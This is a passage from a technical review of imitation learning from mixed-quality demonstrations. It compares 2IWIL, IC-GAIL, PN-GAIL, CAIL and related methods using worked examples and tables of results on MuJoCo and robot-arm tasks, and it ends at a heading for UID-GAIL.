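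With $\alpha=1/3$ and $\lambda=0.7$, the ratio $\alpha/\lambda$ is 0.476. An agent that matches the mixture exactly behaves like the expert 48% of the time and like the weaker demonstrators 52% of the time.

The count of 300 pairs shows why. The agent now has to supply 210 pairs and the non-experts only 90, made up of 27 As and 63 Bs. For the combined pairs to include 150 of each, the agent must supply 123 As and 87 Bs, so it does A 58.6% of the time. The expert does A 90% of the time, and an agent that copied the raw data would do it 50% of the time. If the expert walks 8 metres and the non-experts walk 2, the agent's target is about 4.9 metres, compared with 4 for the raw data.

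The table gives the ideal discriminator's rewards for three agents, with the reward for A first and the reward for B second.

| Agent's share of A | 2IWIL | IC-GAIL without threshold | IC-GAIL with $\tau=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.303 / 0.105 | 1.145 / 0.502 | 1.417 / 0.467 |
| 50% | 1.030 / 0.182 | 0.860 / 0.582 | 0.759 / 0.638 |
| 90% (same as the expert) | 0.693 / 0.693 | 0.693 / 0.693 | 0.527 / 1.025 |

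The threshold strengthens the signal for a very poor agent, which is probably where it helps most. It weakens the signal for the agent at 50%, because that agent is already close to the new target. An agent that behaves exactly like the expert earns more for B than for A, so training would make that agent worse.

The threshold is most needed when little of the data comes from the expert, which is also when it causes the most bias. If the expert supplied 5% of the data, a threshold of 0.7 would give a target with only 7% expert behaviour, hardly better than copying everything. A threshold of 1 removes the non-expert term and leaves plain GAIL on the raw data.

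### The experiments with both methods

Wu and colleagues tested both 2IWIL and IC-GAIL on five MuJoCo tasks. For each task, they trained an optimal policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO, and saved two weaker policies from earlier in training. The three policies supplied equal numbers of state-action pairs. A classifier standing in for human labellers gave confidence scores to a randomly chosen fifth of the pairs. The amount of data varied greatly between tasks.

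| Task | Scored pairs | Unscored pairs | Optimal return | Random return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 500 | 2,000 | 3,467 | −288 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 1,600 | 3,694 | 2 |
| Ant | 120 | 480 | 4,143 | −72 |
| Swimmer | 5 | 20 | 349 | 2 |
| Hopper | 4 | 16 | 3,251 | 18 |

The researchers compared the two methods with three versions of GAIL. The first used all the pairs and ignored the scores. The second used only the scored pairs, without weights, and the third weighted those pairs by their scores, as 2IWIL does in its second step. The researchers ran every method with five random seeds and rescaled the returns so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is that of the optimal policy.

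2IWIL and IC-GAIL beat all three baselines by a large margin. Without the unscored data, the weighted version of GAIL beat the unweighted one on every task, so weighting helped. But weighted GAIL still fell well short of an optimal policy, so the scored pairs were not enough by themselves. Plain GAIL did much worse than the two new methods with as many demonstrations, so more data without scores was not enough either.

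IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but, according to Wu and colleagues, ended with better performance. They suggest choosing 2IWIL when practice in the environment is limited. Both methods need a lot of practice, though. Training runs lasted from about 3,000 rounds on Hopper to more than 12,000 on HalfCheetah. If every round collects a full batch of 5,000 steps, that is about 15 million steps on Hopper and more than 60 million on HalfCheetah.

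#### Near-optimal results from a biased target

Wu and colleagues report that IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy on four of the five tasks despite the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with a target that is 52% non-expert behaviour. If the agent matched that target exactly, its rescaled return would be roughly $0.476+0.524m$, where $m$ is the average score of the two weaker policies. For the agent to reach 0.9, the weaker policies would have to average about 0.81.

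The paper does not list their returns, so they may have been that good. But then an agent that copied all the data would reach about 0.87, and plain GAIL should have finished close behind IC-GAIL, whereas it actually finished far behind. The comparison is not conclusive, because GAIL often does worse than the average of its data, as it did in Pan and colleagues' tests. Still, IC-GAIL's success probably depends on something the theory of exact matching leaves out, such as how far training gets before it stops. Runs with several values of $\tau$ would help settle this, but the published results all use 0.7.

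#### The weak result on Walker2d

Both methods improved much less on Walker2d than on the other tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the Walker2d confidence scores held too little information, because weighted GAIL on the scored pairs reached only about 0.2 there, compared with at least 0.4 on every other task. The number of scores alone cannot explain this, since Walker2d had 400 and Hopper had four. The Walker2d scores may have been less informative, or the task may need more of them.

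In *PN-GAIL*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) later ran both methods on the demonstrations and scores that accompany the 2IWIL code. On Walker2d, neither did better than plain GAIL. They think the low average score of the Walker2d demonstrations may be the cause. If so, the scores may have been wrong, because the expert supplied a third of the data on every task, so correct scores would average about a third. Their table also lists 100 pairs for Hopper where the original paper lists 20, so it is unclear how little data the Hopper result needed.

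Other tasks had problems too. On HalfCheetah, the discriminator got stuck partway through training, which held back every method. On Ant, performance fell sharply at the start, then recovered.

#### How much the unscored pairs help

On Ant, Wu and colleagues kept all 120 scored pairs and reduced the unscored ones to 60% and then 20% of the original 480. Both 2IWIL and IC-GAIL did better with more unscored data. The extra pairs could help 2IWIL by improving its classifier or by serving as additional demonstrations, and the experiment does not separate these effects. IC-GAIL has no classifier, so its benefit must come from a better estimate of the whole mixture.

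Wu and colleagues compare this with earlier work on reinforcement learning with rare rewards, in which an agent first follows mediocre demonstrations and then improves on them whenever it finds a reward. In IC-GAIL, the agent uses the unscored data to learn roughly how to move and the few scores to refine the result.

### Why the discriminator is not a reusable reward

2IWIL and IC-GAIL both train the policy on $-\log D_w(x)$. Theorem 4.4 implies that this function, unlike the reward T-REX learns, would not work as a reward for training a new agent later. Once the original agent matches its target, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair, so every action earns the same reward of 0.693. A new agent trained on that function would learn nothing about walking, and if episodes ended when it fell, it would learn only to prolong them.

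Saving the discriminator earlier does not solve the problem, because its output depends on the agent it was trained against. In the table above, 2IWIL's reward for A falls from 2.303 to 1.030 to 0.693 as the agent does A more often, although A has not changed. These rewards show what the current agent should do more of, and they are useful only if the discriminator is updated as the agent changes.

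If the discriminator were frozen when the agent was doing A half the time, A would always earn 1.030 and B 0.182. A new agent would then learn to do A every time, even though the expert does B a tenth of the time. This does not happen in normal training, because the discriminator keeps updating and the reward for B rises as soon as the agent does B too rarely.

T-REX's reward does not depend on any particular agent, so the same function can score old recordings or train another policy, as in TROFI. However, the reward is fixed, so nothing corrects it when an agent starts to exploit its errors. A discriminator trains on the agent's latest behaviour in every round, so it can detect when the agent drifts away from the demonstrations.

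### PN-GAIL

Liu and colleagues propose positive-negative GAIL (PN-GAIL), which predicts the missing scores with a classifier, as 2IWIL does, and uses $1-r$ to represent non-expert behaviour, as IC-GAIL does.

Liu and colleagues mainly criticize 2IWIL because its weighted data depend on both a pair's score and how often the pair occurs, so a common pair with a low score can outweigh a rare pair with a high one. In their example, one action has a score of 0.2 and another has a score of 0.8, but the first is five times as common. Its total weight is $5\times0.2=1.0$, against 0.8 for the second. The discriminator therefore treats the low-scoring action as more typical of the expert, which they say leads to a poor policy. Their only objection to IC-GAIL is that it learns slowly.

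Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores mean. Wu and colleagues define a score as the probability that the expert produced the pair, and under that definition 2IWIL's weights are correct. Out of 60 such pairs, 50 would be the common action and 10 the rare one. The expert would have produced 10 of the common pairs and 8 of the rare ones, so the expert chooses the common, low-scoring action more often. The weights are wrong only if the scores measure something else, such as how good the action is.

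#### The objective and its target

PN-GAIL's objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_w\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log D_w(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)\log(1-D_w(x))]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[(1-r(x))\log D_w(x)].$$

The first two terms resemble 2IWIL. The third teaches the discriminator to put probable non-expert pairs in the same class as the agent's, where they earn little reward. For a fixed agent, the best discriminator is

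$$D(x)=\frac{(1-r(x))\,p(x)+p_\theta(x)}{p(x)+p_\theta(x)}.$$

The reward $-\log D(x)$ then cannot exceed $-\log(1-r(x))$, which is 0.916 for an A and 0.069 for a B. In 2IWIL, the reward for a pair grows without limit as the agent stops producing it, even if the pair's score is low.

IC-GAIL contains the same $(1-r)$ term, where it balances the non-expert pairs in the unweighted demonstrations. PN-GAIL's weights have already reduced the influence of those pairs, so the extra term pushes the agent away from them. Liu and colleagues prove that training pulls the agent towards the data as a whole and away from the non-expert part, and conclude that the agent imitates only the optimal demonstrations.

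That conclusion is too strong. If the agent could produce any distribution of pairs, setting the derivative of the objective to zero would give

$$p_\theta(x)\propto p(x)\,\max\{0,\;r(x)-c\},$$

with a cut-off $c$ that depends on the data. PN-GAIL's ideal agent drops every pair with a score below the cut-off and favours high scores more strongly than the expert did. In the example of Liu and colleagues, the cut-off is 0.15 and the agent chooses the high-scoring action 72% of the time, against 44% under 2IWIL. In the A/B example the cut-off is 0.2, so the agent always does A and never the expert's occasional B.

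If scores measure quality, this may be what the user wants. If they are probabilities, PN-GAIL exaggerates the difference between the expert and the others. The exaggeration disappears when the expert and the others never produce the same pairs, because every score is then 0 or 1. A robot with many joints may come close to this case, since two policies seldom make exactly the same movement.

#### A more accurate classifier

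Liu and colleagues also changed 2IWIL's classifier because it overfits, rating scored pairs too high and unscored pairs too low. Their balanced version counts the unscored pairs as both expert and non-expert examples, and subtracts the same quantity for the scored pairs, so the expected loss stays the same. The table shows the average absolute error of the predicted scores.

| Task | 2IWIL's classifier | Balanced classifier |
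|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.213 | 0.056 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.184 | 0.057 |
| Hopper | 0.307 | 0.169 |
| Pendulum | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Swimmer | 0.362 | 0.286 |
| Walker2d | 0.132 | 0.014 |

Errors of 0.2 or 0.3 are large when the average score should be about a third. They may explain how IC-GAIL, despite its biased target, could overtake 2IWIL in the original experiments.

The balanced classifier also limits the total effect of the added terms to a narrow range, ±0.01 on most tasks. Outside that range, the unscored pairs have no influence on training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from relying less on the unscored pairs rather than using them better.

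#### Results against 2IWIL and IC-GAIL

Liu and colleagues tested PN-GAIL on the same five MuJoCo tasks and on Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum up and balance it. They scored a fifth of the pairs and used five seeds. PN-GAIL had the highest return on all six tasks. Removing either the new objective or the new classifier lowered its performance, a lot on some tasks and very little on others.

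IC-GAIL also needed few confidence scores. On the Ant task, its performance fell only slightly when the share of state-action pairs with scores dropped from 20% to 1%, which is six pairs if the data set had its usual 600.

The largest differences came from two tests with few expert demonstrations. On Pendulum, the expert supplied a fifth of the data, and Liu and colleagues report that PN-GAIL learned a near-optimal policy while the other methods failed. In an extra test on Ant, where the expert supplied one pair in eleven, only PN-GAIL learned anything useful from the scores. The other methods, including 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, performed about as well as plain GAIL.

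In both tests, the confidence scores were the task's true rewards, rescaled. A reward measures how good an action is, not how likely the expert was to produce it, so these scores do not meet the assumption behind 2IWIL and IC-GAIL. They suit PN-GAIL much better because it favours high scores, and they also give the learner a sample of the reward, which imitation learning is supposed to work without. The tests are good evidence that PN-GAIL handles scores that measure quality better. For scores meant as probabilities, the five MuJoCo tasks are a fairer comparison, and PN-GAIL's lead there is weaker evidence in its favour.

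"Near-optimal" is also an overstatement for Pendulum. In a separate comparison on the same data, PN-GAIL's average return was −466, which is 68% of the way from a random policy's return (−1,201) to the optimal policy's (−117).

Liu and colleagues also included T-REX and D-REX in the same comparison, using rankings built from the confidence scores. T-REX earned −1,074 and D-REX −1,533, which is worse than random. But the data contained only 1,000 state-action pairs, or five attempts of the usual 200 steps, so there was very little to rank.

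## Can people supply confidence scores?

Wu and colleagues argue that confidence scores can be easier to obtain than good demonstrations, because judging is easier than performing. Playing basketball well takes knowledge of the game, quick decisions and fine control of the fingers, while scoring someone else's play takes only knowledge of the game, so ordinary fans could do it. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL also need scores for only part of the data, at most 500 state-action pairs per task in the original experiments. If each score took 16 seconds, the time Merk and colleagues' drone annotator needed per comparison, 500 scores would take a little over two hours.

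The amount of work looks manageable, but it is less clear that a fan could give the right numbers. Wu and colleagues describe the scores as the quality of demonstrations in their abstract, as the probability that a trajectory is optimal in their introduction, and as the probability that the expert produced a given state-action pair in their formal definition. Both methods depend on the formal definition, while a fan would more naturally judge quality.

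### A score depends on the other demonstrators

Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, gives the score that a perfect labeller would assign:

$$\frac{r(x)}{1-r(x)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{opt}}(x)}{p_{\text{non}}(x)}.$$

The labeller needs to know the expert's share of the data, how often the expert produces the pair, and how often the other demonstrators do. A knowledgeable fan may have a fair idea of what an expert would do, but nobody can know what the others do without watching much of the data.

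The earlier example has two kinds of pair, A and B, and the expert supplies a third of the data. We can vary the example by replacing the other demonstrators with better ones and leaving the expert unchanged.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| How often the expert does it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| How often the original others do it | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Correct score with the original others | 0.6 | 0.067 |
| How often the better others do it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
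| Correct score with the better others | 0.36 | 0.2 |

The score of A falls from 0.6 to 0.36 because nearly everyone now does A, so seeing A is weaker evidence that the expert did it. The score of B triples. Scores from one data set are therefore wrong for another. If the old scores were used on the new data, the agent would aim to do B 2% of the time, while the expert does it 10% of the time.

Someone who rates how good an action looks would give the same scores in both cases, say 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. 2IWIL would then train its agent to do A 75% of the time with the original demonstrators and 94% with the better ones. The expert does A 90% of the time, so both targets are wrong, and the target changes whenever the weaker demonstrators change.

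Good actions in bad situations cause a worse error. Suppose the expert walker spends 1% of its steps recovering from a stumble and always recovers well. The weaker walkers spend 10% of their steps recovering and do it well half the time. If the expert again supplies a third of the data, the correct score for a good recovery is only 0.09, because most of the good recoveries in the data come from the weaker walkers. A viewer would probably rate such a recovery highly, since it is the right thing to do after a stumble. If the viewer gave it 0.9 and scored everything else correctly, good recoveries would make up 9% of the weighted data instead of 1%. Training would then push the agent to stumble more, because it has to stumble before it can recover.

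### What else the labeller has to do

Each confidence score applies to a single state and action. For the four-legged Ant, the state is 111 numbers describing the body, and the action is 8 more. One step of these simulations lasts a twentieth of a second or less, so a person would have to watch the moments before and after it, and would probably end up scoring the whole stride.

The scored pairs must be a random sample, so the labeller can't choose the informative moments. They also can't save time by scoring one recording from start to finish, because it may come from a single demonstrator. On Ant, the labeller would have to score 120 scattered moments. The demonstrators may behave much alike at many of these, and the correct score is then close to the expert's share of the data, whatever the action looks like.

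Both methods also assume that an optimal policy produced some of the data. If nobody performed optimally, every correct score is zero. A user could instead treat the best demonstrator as the expert.

The basketball example doesn't fit this looser reading well either. Wu and colleagues attribute imperfect demonstrations to limited attention and distractions, which affect every player. The "expert" would then be any player at the moments when they play optimally, and there is no record of which moments those are.

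This makes the labeller's calibration hard to check. A labeller is calibrated if, for instance, about 60% of the pairs they score 0.6 are the expert's. To test that, someone must know who produced each pair. But anyone who knows that has little need for scores, because they can train the classifier on the demonstrators' identities or imitate the expert's recordings. The check also takes about 90 pairs with a score near 0.6 to estimate the true share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues list four scored pairs for Hopper in total.

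### Generous and cautious labellers

The mean score also sets the class prior $\alpha$, so a labeller's habits affect both the weights and the prior. The table shows the effect for the original A/B example. The last two columns give how often the agent would do A, assuming that it matches its target exactly and, for 2IWIL, that the classifier reproduces the labeller's scores. The expert does A 90% of the time, and A makes up 50% of the raw data.

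| Labeller | Score of A | Score of B | Mean score | A in 2IWIL | A in IC-GAIL, $\tau=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 90% | 59% |
| Adds 0.2 to every score | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 75% | 62% |
| Multiplies every score by 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 90% | 67% |
| Moves every score halfway to 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 66% | 55% |
| Gives only 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 71% |

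How labellers inflate their scores matters a great deal. Multiplying every score by the same number does no harm in 2IWIL, which depends only on the ratios between scores. Adding the same amount to every score makes the agent do B 25% of the time, two and a half times as often as the expert. The cautious labeller, who avoids extreme scores, raises this to 34%. People who are unsure of their answers seem likely to score this way.

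IC-GAIL looks less sensitive only because its threshold has already moved the target most of the way towards the raw data. Scores that are too high happen to reverse part of that shift.

Wu and colleagues tested inaccurate scores only on Ant, by adding Gaussian noise to each score, and both methods still performed well. They conclude that the methods are "robust enough to human labelers", which goes well beyond what they tested. Independent noise is about the mildest error a labeller could make, because it largely cancels out. With 120 scores, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 shifts the mean score by only about 0.02, whereas a labeller who adds 0.2 to every score shifts the mean by 0.2 however many pairs they score. If a labeller consistently overrates long strides, the classifier will learn to treat long strides as a sign of expert behaviour.

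### Where the experiments got their scores

Wu and colleagues got the confidence scores in their experiments from a classifier instead of from people. They trained it beforehand on the demonstration data. They knew which pairs came from the optimal policy, and the classifier could presumably learn from that. It therefore estimated the quantity the theory requires, for single pairs and relative to that data set.

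The artificial labeller may also have made learning easier for 2IWIL. If 2IWIL's own classifier was a similar network, it could reproduce the labeller's scores more easily than a person's judgments, which might help explain why so few scores were enough. With four scores, even the estimate of the class prior is very uncertain. If the scores were all close to 0 or 1 and the true prior was 0.33, their mean would have a standard error of about 0.24.

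Later researchers needed confidence scores to compare their methods with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, say that manual confidence labels are hard to obtain in practice, and had none for their own data. They gave scores to 20% of the data, using each demonstrator's normalised reward as the score for that demonstrator's pairs, so a good demonstrator's clumsy steps got the same score as their best ones. Two of the PN-GAIL tests also used rescaled rewards as scores.

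How far off these substitute scores are depends on the data. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the weak HalfCheetah demonstrations had an average return of 567, against 4,624 for the expert. If normalising means dividing by the expert's return, the weak pairs get a score of 0.12, which is fairly close to the correct score of zero if the two demonstrators never made the same movement. But if the weak demonstrator supplied nine tenths of the data, slightly more than half of the weighted data would still be weak. Wang and colleagues' own method beat both 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, and some of the difference may come from the substitute scores.

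### What people have labelled on robot data

There seems to be no published study in which people estimated the probability that an expert produced a given state-action pair, so the calibration of such estimates is unknown. Several recent studies collected coarser labels for robot data.

The coarsest label is success or failure. In *PROVE* (2026), a study of automatic evaluation for mobile robots, an annotator judged attempts by a fixed rubric, mainly from the opening scene and the final camera views. A second annotator independently relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen attempts and agreed on 95.4% of them, a figure that isn't corrected for chance agreement.

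People can also separate good successes from poor ones. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted successful attempts into high, medium and low quality. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robotics experts had helped define the levels for each task in advance. For example, when the robot had to move one object near another, a medium-quality attempt could include at most one collision or one drop.

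The most detailed evidence comes from Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Eval-Actions*, who had ten experts rate whole recordings from 1 to 10 using a rubric that covered success, smoothness, visible collisions and speed. Each expert's ranking correlated with the other experts' ratings at 0.91 on average. The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.88, meaning that about 88% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between recordings. This measure also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, so the experts can't have differed much in how strict they were. However, they were told whether each attempt had succeeded, which probably raised their agreement, and a bias shared by all ten would not lower it.

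So people with a written rubric can rate whole attempts consistently, which makes their ratings useful as quality labels but much less useful for 2IWIL. A rating of 7 out of 10 is not a probability of 0.7, and it doesn't depend on the other recordings in the data set, as a confidence score does. Converting ratings into confidence scores would require some known expert data to estimate how often the expert earns each rating.

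Asking people for numbers may be a mistake. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of labelling a robot's progress through a task, using 12 annotators and 100 recordings. Two reviewers checked whether each annotation followed the instructions.

| What annotators did | Accepted without revision | Minutes per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
| Gave numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
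| Marked poor or failed stretches | 90% | 1.4 |
| Marked where each subtask ended | 96% | 1.1 |
| Marked both | 90% | 1.5 |

Numerical scoring was the slowest method and the one annotators most often got wrong. In the version the researchers adopted, annotators mark both kinds of event and a program turns the marks into numbers. The acceptance rate measures only whether annotators followed the instructions, not whether they agreed with each other. Progress is also a different quantity from confidence, though probably easier to estimate, since a viewer can see how much of the task remains.

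### Borrowing scores from a related environment

Another option is to collect the scores in an environment where they are easier to get. Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, argue that a complex environment needs many labels to cover its states and actions, and that crowd workers' labels can be very noisy. They start from scored demonstrations in a source environment, such as a simulation, and unscored demonstrations in the target environment, such as the real robot. The robots in the two environments may have different joints and sensors.

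The method has three steps:

1. Train an encoder that turns each source state-action pair into a list of features, together with a decoder that predicts the score from those features.
2. Freeze both networks and train a second encoder for the target environment. Discriminators try to tell source features from target features, and the new encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.
3. Predict scores for the target demonstrations with the new encoder and the old decoder, and use them as weights in imitation learning.

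Matching single moments could pair the wrong ones. If two robots make a burger, one placing the bottom bun might be matched with the other placing the top bun. The discriminators therefore also compare short sequences of various lengths, where the bottom bun comes before the filling. Another set of discriminators compares the sequences of predicted scores.

For this to work, the two environments must correspond. Whenever the robots are in matching states, each action by one robot must have a counterpart for the other that leaves them in matching states again. This mapping has to exist, but the user doesn't have to know it. Cao and colleagues call this requirement the method's main limitation.

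The table compares GAIL without scores, with transferred scores, and with the true scores for the target data. The first two rows give average returns and the last two give success rates.

| Target task | Source | No scores | Transferred scores | True scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint Reacher | One-joint Reacher | −47.1 | −39.5 | −28.7 |
| Five-legged Ant | Four-legged Ant | 508 | 1,556 | 1,623 |
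| Five-joint arm, easier data | Seven-joint arm | 42.8% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Five-joint arm, harder data | Seven-joint arm | 21.2% | 52.4% | 59.6% |

Transferred scores achieved 94% of the possible improvement on Ant and more than 80% on both versions of the arm task. On Reacher they achieved only 41%, although Cao and colleagues call that result comparable to using the true scores. The method also beat plain GAIL when scores were transferred from a simulated arm to a real one that had to put a cube on a shelf.

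Someone or something still has to score the source demonstrations, and whether those scores carry over to another robot depends on what they measure. Cao and colleagues define confidence as how useful a state-action pair is, which can carry over. The probability that an expert produced the pair would carry over only if the source and target data had a similar mix of demonstrators. The second step has a similar weakness because it makes the target features and scores resemble the source ones overall. If most source demonstrations were good and most target demonstrations were poor, it could give poor demonstrations high scores.

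Cao and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of source demonstrations while keeping the target data fixed. On Ant, the return fell from 1,525 to 1,346 as the source mix became less like the target mix. But every listed mix of 200 demonstrations had one optimal demonstration and five from the next-best policy, so only the proportions of the weaker ones changed. In the more demanding Reacher test, the optimal share of the source data went from 94% to 5%, and the return fell only from −36.7 to −39.5, a drop smaller than the variation between runs in most of the mixes.

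## Weighting demonstrations without confidence scores

Several methods learn the weights during training, so nobody has to score the demonstrations. They still need extra information or assumptions, because the demonstrations alone are consistent with opposite conclusions about who the expert was. Some use a few rankings or the demonstrators' identities. Others assume that good behaviour is common in the data, or that poor demonstrators act like noisy versions of good ones.

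### CAIL: weights from a few rankings

Confidence-aware imitation learning (CAIL), by Zhang and colleagues, gives every state-action pair a weight and adjusts the weights to fit a small set of rankings. In most of their experiments, they ranked 5% of the recordings.

CAIL imitates the weighted data with AIRL and uses the reward in AIRL's discriminator to predict each ranked demonstration's return. If the predicted returns put two demonstrations in the wrong order, the ranking loss for that pair is the difference between those returns. Otherwise, the loss is zero.

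Each round has three steps:

1. Take a trial training step on the imitation loss, using the current weights.
2. Measure the ranking loss after that step, and change the weights in the direction that would have made it lower.
3. Undo the trial step and take a real one with the new weights.

Write $v_i$ for the weight of pair $i$ and $\ell_i$ for the imitation loss on that pair. If the trial step has size $\mu$ and moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the chain rule gives

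$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{rank}}(\theta')}{\partial v_i}=-\mu\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{rank}}(\theta').$$

A pair therefore gains weight when learning from it also corrects the ranking. For example, the reward might wrongly rank an 8-metre walk below a 2-metre one. Learning from upright strides increases their reward, which raises the 8-metre walk's total reward more, so those pairs gain weight, while pairs from a fall lose weight. The formula also applies to recordings that nobody ranked, so a few rankings can affect all the weights.

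Zhang and colleagues prove that the ranking loss never rises if the two gradients point in similar enough directions. Their proof skips any update where the gradients don't. They also prove that the gradient with respect to the weights shrinks towards zero, and conclude that the weights approach the best ones. The shrinking gradient is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the proof makes $\mu$ inversely proportional to the number of training steps. The formula above is proportional to $\mu$, so the gradient shrinks whether or not the weights are any good.

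#### Ranking and confidence methods on the same data

The experiments are more informative because they compare both families on the same data. For Reacher and Ant, five policies ranging from very poor to optimal each supplied a fifth of the recordings. In the other two tasks, a simulated and a real robot arm had to carry a bottle round an obstacle to a platform, and the researchers scripted demonstrations of varying quality. Each data set had 200 recordings, ten of which were ranked.

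T-REX received the same ten ranked recordings, while D-REX and SSRR generated their own rankings. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL need confidence scores, so Zhang and colleagues assigned them at even intervals along the ranking, from 0 for the worst recording to 1 for the best. They also rebuilt 2IWIL on AIRL to make the comparison fairer. The table shows average returns, with the best available policy in the last row.

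| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −62.9 | −34.3 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −120.6 | −52.4 |
| AIRL | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237.0 | −597.8 |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 | 1,526 | −349.5 | −550.2 |
| GAIL | −60.9 | 998 | −527.6 | −532.9 |
| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 | −1,933.9 | −2,003.7 |
| SSRR | −70.0 | −105 | −2,077.6 | −2,154.2 |
| D-REX | −78.1 | −2,468 | −1,817.2 | −1,538.1 |
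| Best policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35.4 | −31.1 |

CAIL had the highest average on every task, but its lead over 2IWIL could be due to chance on Ant (p = 0.14) and on the simulated arm (p = 0.097). When the researchers removed the optimal recordings from the Ant data, CAIL still came first, and its lead over 2IWIL was significant.

2IWIL did well considering the scores it had. If each policy supplied two of the ten ranked recordings, the optimal policy's recordings would have an average score of 0.94 and the next best policy's 0.72. Weighting by these scores would raise the optimal policy's share of the data from 20% to only 38%. Correct scores would have raised it to nearly 100%, if the five policies rarely produced the same pairs. The comparison therefore tests 2IWIL with scores converted from rankings, and the method may do better with real scores.

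The ranking methods did very badly, and on Ant two of them scored far below the −72 that a random policy earned in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Ant's reward function penalises energy use, so an agent can lose a lot of reward by moving violently. T-REX's original experiments used a torque penalty, which would discourage such movement. T-REX also had less data than the imitation methods because it ignores the 190 unranked recordings. Since the data included optimal behaviour, T-REX could not improve on the best demonstration.

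#### How many rankings CAIL needs

On Reacher, Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of ranked recordings.

| Recordings ranked | CAIL | 2IWIL | IC-GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8.0 | −33.5 | −56.4 | −83.7 |
| 10 | −7.3 | −23.3 | −61.0 | −82.3 |
| 100 | −7.5 | −30.0 | −44.6 | −38.6 |
| 200 | −7.8 | −25.2 | −57.1 | −27.2 |

T-REX improves steadily once it has many rankings, and with all 200 recordings ranked it does about as well as 2IWIL. CAIL's results hardly change with more rankings, and a single comparison between two recordings seems to help it as much as all 19,900 possible comparisons. But AIRL without any ranking reached only −25.9.

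A single comparison might be enough to show which end of the data is better, with the structure of the data providing the remaining information. But the ranking loss is zero when the pair is correctly ordered, so the comparison can guide the weights only while the reward orders the pair incorrectly. Repeating the experiment with the comparison reversed would show how much the result depends on the label.

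CAIL also needs a lot of interaction with the environment. A run on the real arm took about 39 hours on average. Zhang and colleagues add that the data must contain some useful behaviour and that the demonstrator and the agent must have the same dynamics.

Preference-aided imitation learning (PAIL) also sets weights from comparisons. As Pan and colleagues describe it, PAIL learns a reward from people's pairwise preferences and uses it to reweight the demonstrations. It also adds the agent's own best trajectories to the training data, which in principle lets the agent learn from behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

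### Weights from the agent's own training

Some methods take the weights from networks they are training anyway. The simplest is BCND, a 2021 version of behavioural cloning by Sasaki and Yamashina. It trains a clone and then weights each demonstrated action by the probability the clone gives it. This favours common actions over rare ones, so it helps only if the good actions are the common ones.

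The earlier A/B example shows what happens when they aren't. The expert does A 90% of the time and the others 30%. The table shows how often the clone does A after ordinary cloning and after one and two rounds of reweighting.

| Expert's share of the data | Ordinary cloning | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 93% | 98% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 24% | 15% |

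The weights help when the expert supplies half the data, but when the expert supplies a tenth, they make the clone worse than if it had copied everything. Further rounds push the clone towards the most common action, even in the first row, where it already does A more often than the expert does.

Wang, Du and Xu (*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, 2023) argue that BCND's weights drift in this way when poor demonstrations dominate. They make a related criticism of WGAIL, a weighted version of GAIL from 2021. WGAIL rests on a proof that the best weight for an action is proportional to $\exp A(s,a)$, where the advantage $A$ is how much better the action is than the average choice in that state. The advantage is unknown, so WGAIL estimates it from the discriminator and the agent's policy.

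The ideal GAIL discriminator shows how such an estimate can work. Its output satisfies $(1-D)/D=p_{\text{demo}}/p_\theta$, and multiplying by the agent's policy gives

$$\frac{1-D(s,a)}{D(s,a)}\,\pi_\theta(a|s)=\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(s)}{p_\theta(s)}\,\pi_{\text{demo}}(a|s).$$

In states that the agent and the demonstrators visit equally often, this estimate equals the demonstrators' probability of taking the action. In the entropy-based theory behind AIRL, an expert takes each action with probability $\exp A$, so the estimate is right if the data come from an expert. If the data come from a crowd, it measures how popular the action is with the crowd. A weight based on this estimate would have the same weakness as BCND's.

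Wang and colleagues caution that WGAIL's weights may stop being informative when poor data disrupt training, because the weights depend on how well training is going. On Ant, they reduced the share of optimal data from a half to a sixth. When half the data were optimal, WGAIL was the best method and BCND clearly beat ordinary behavioral cloning. When less than a quarter were optimal, WGAIL did about as well as plain GAIL, and BCND did worse than ordinary behavioral cloning.

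#### UID-GAIL

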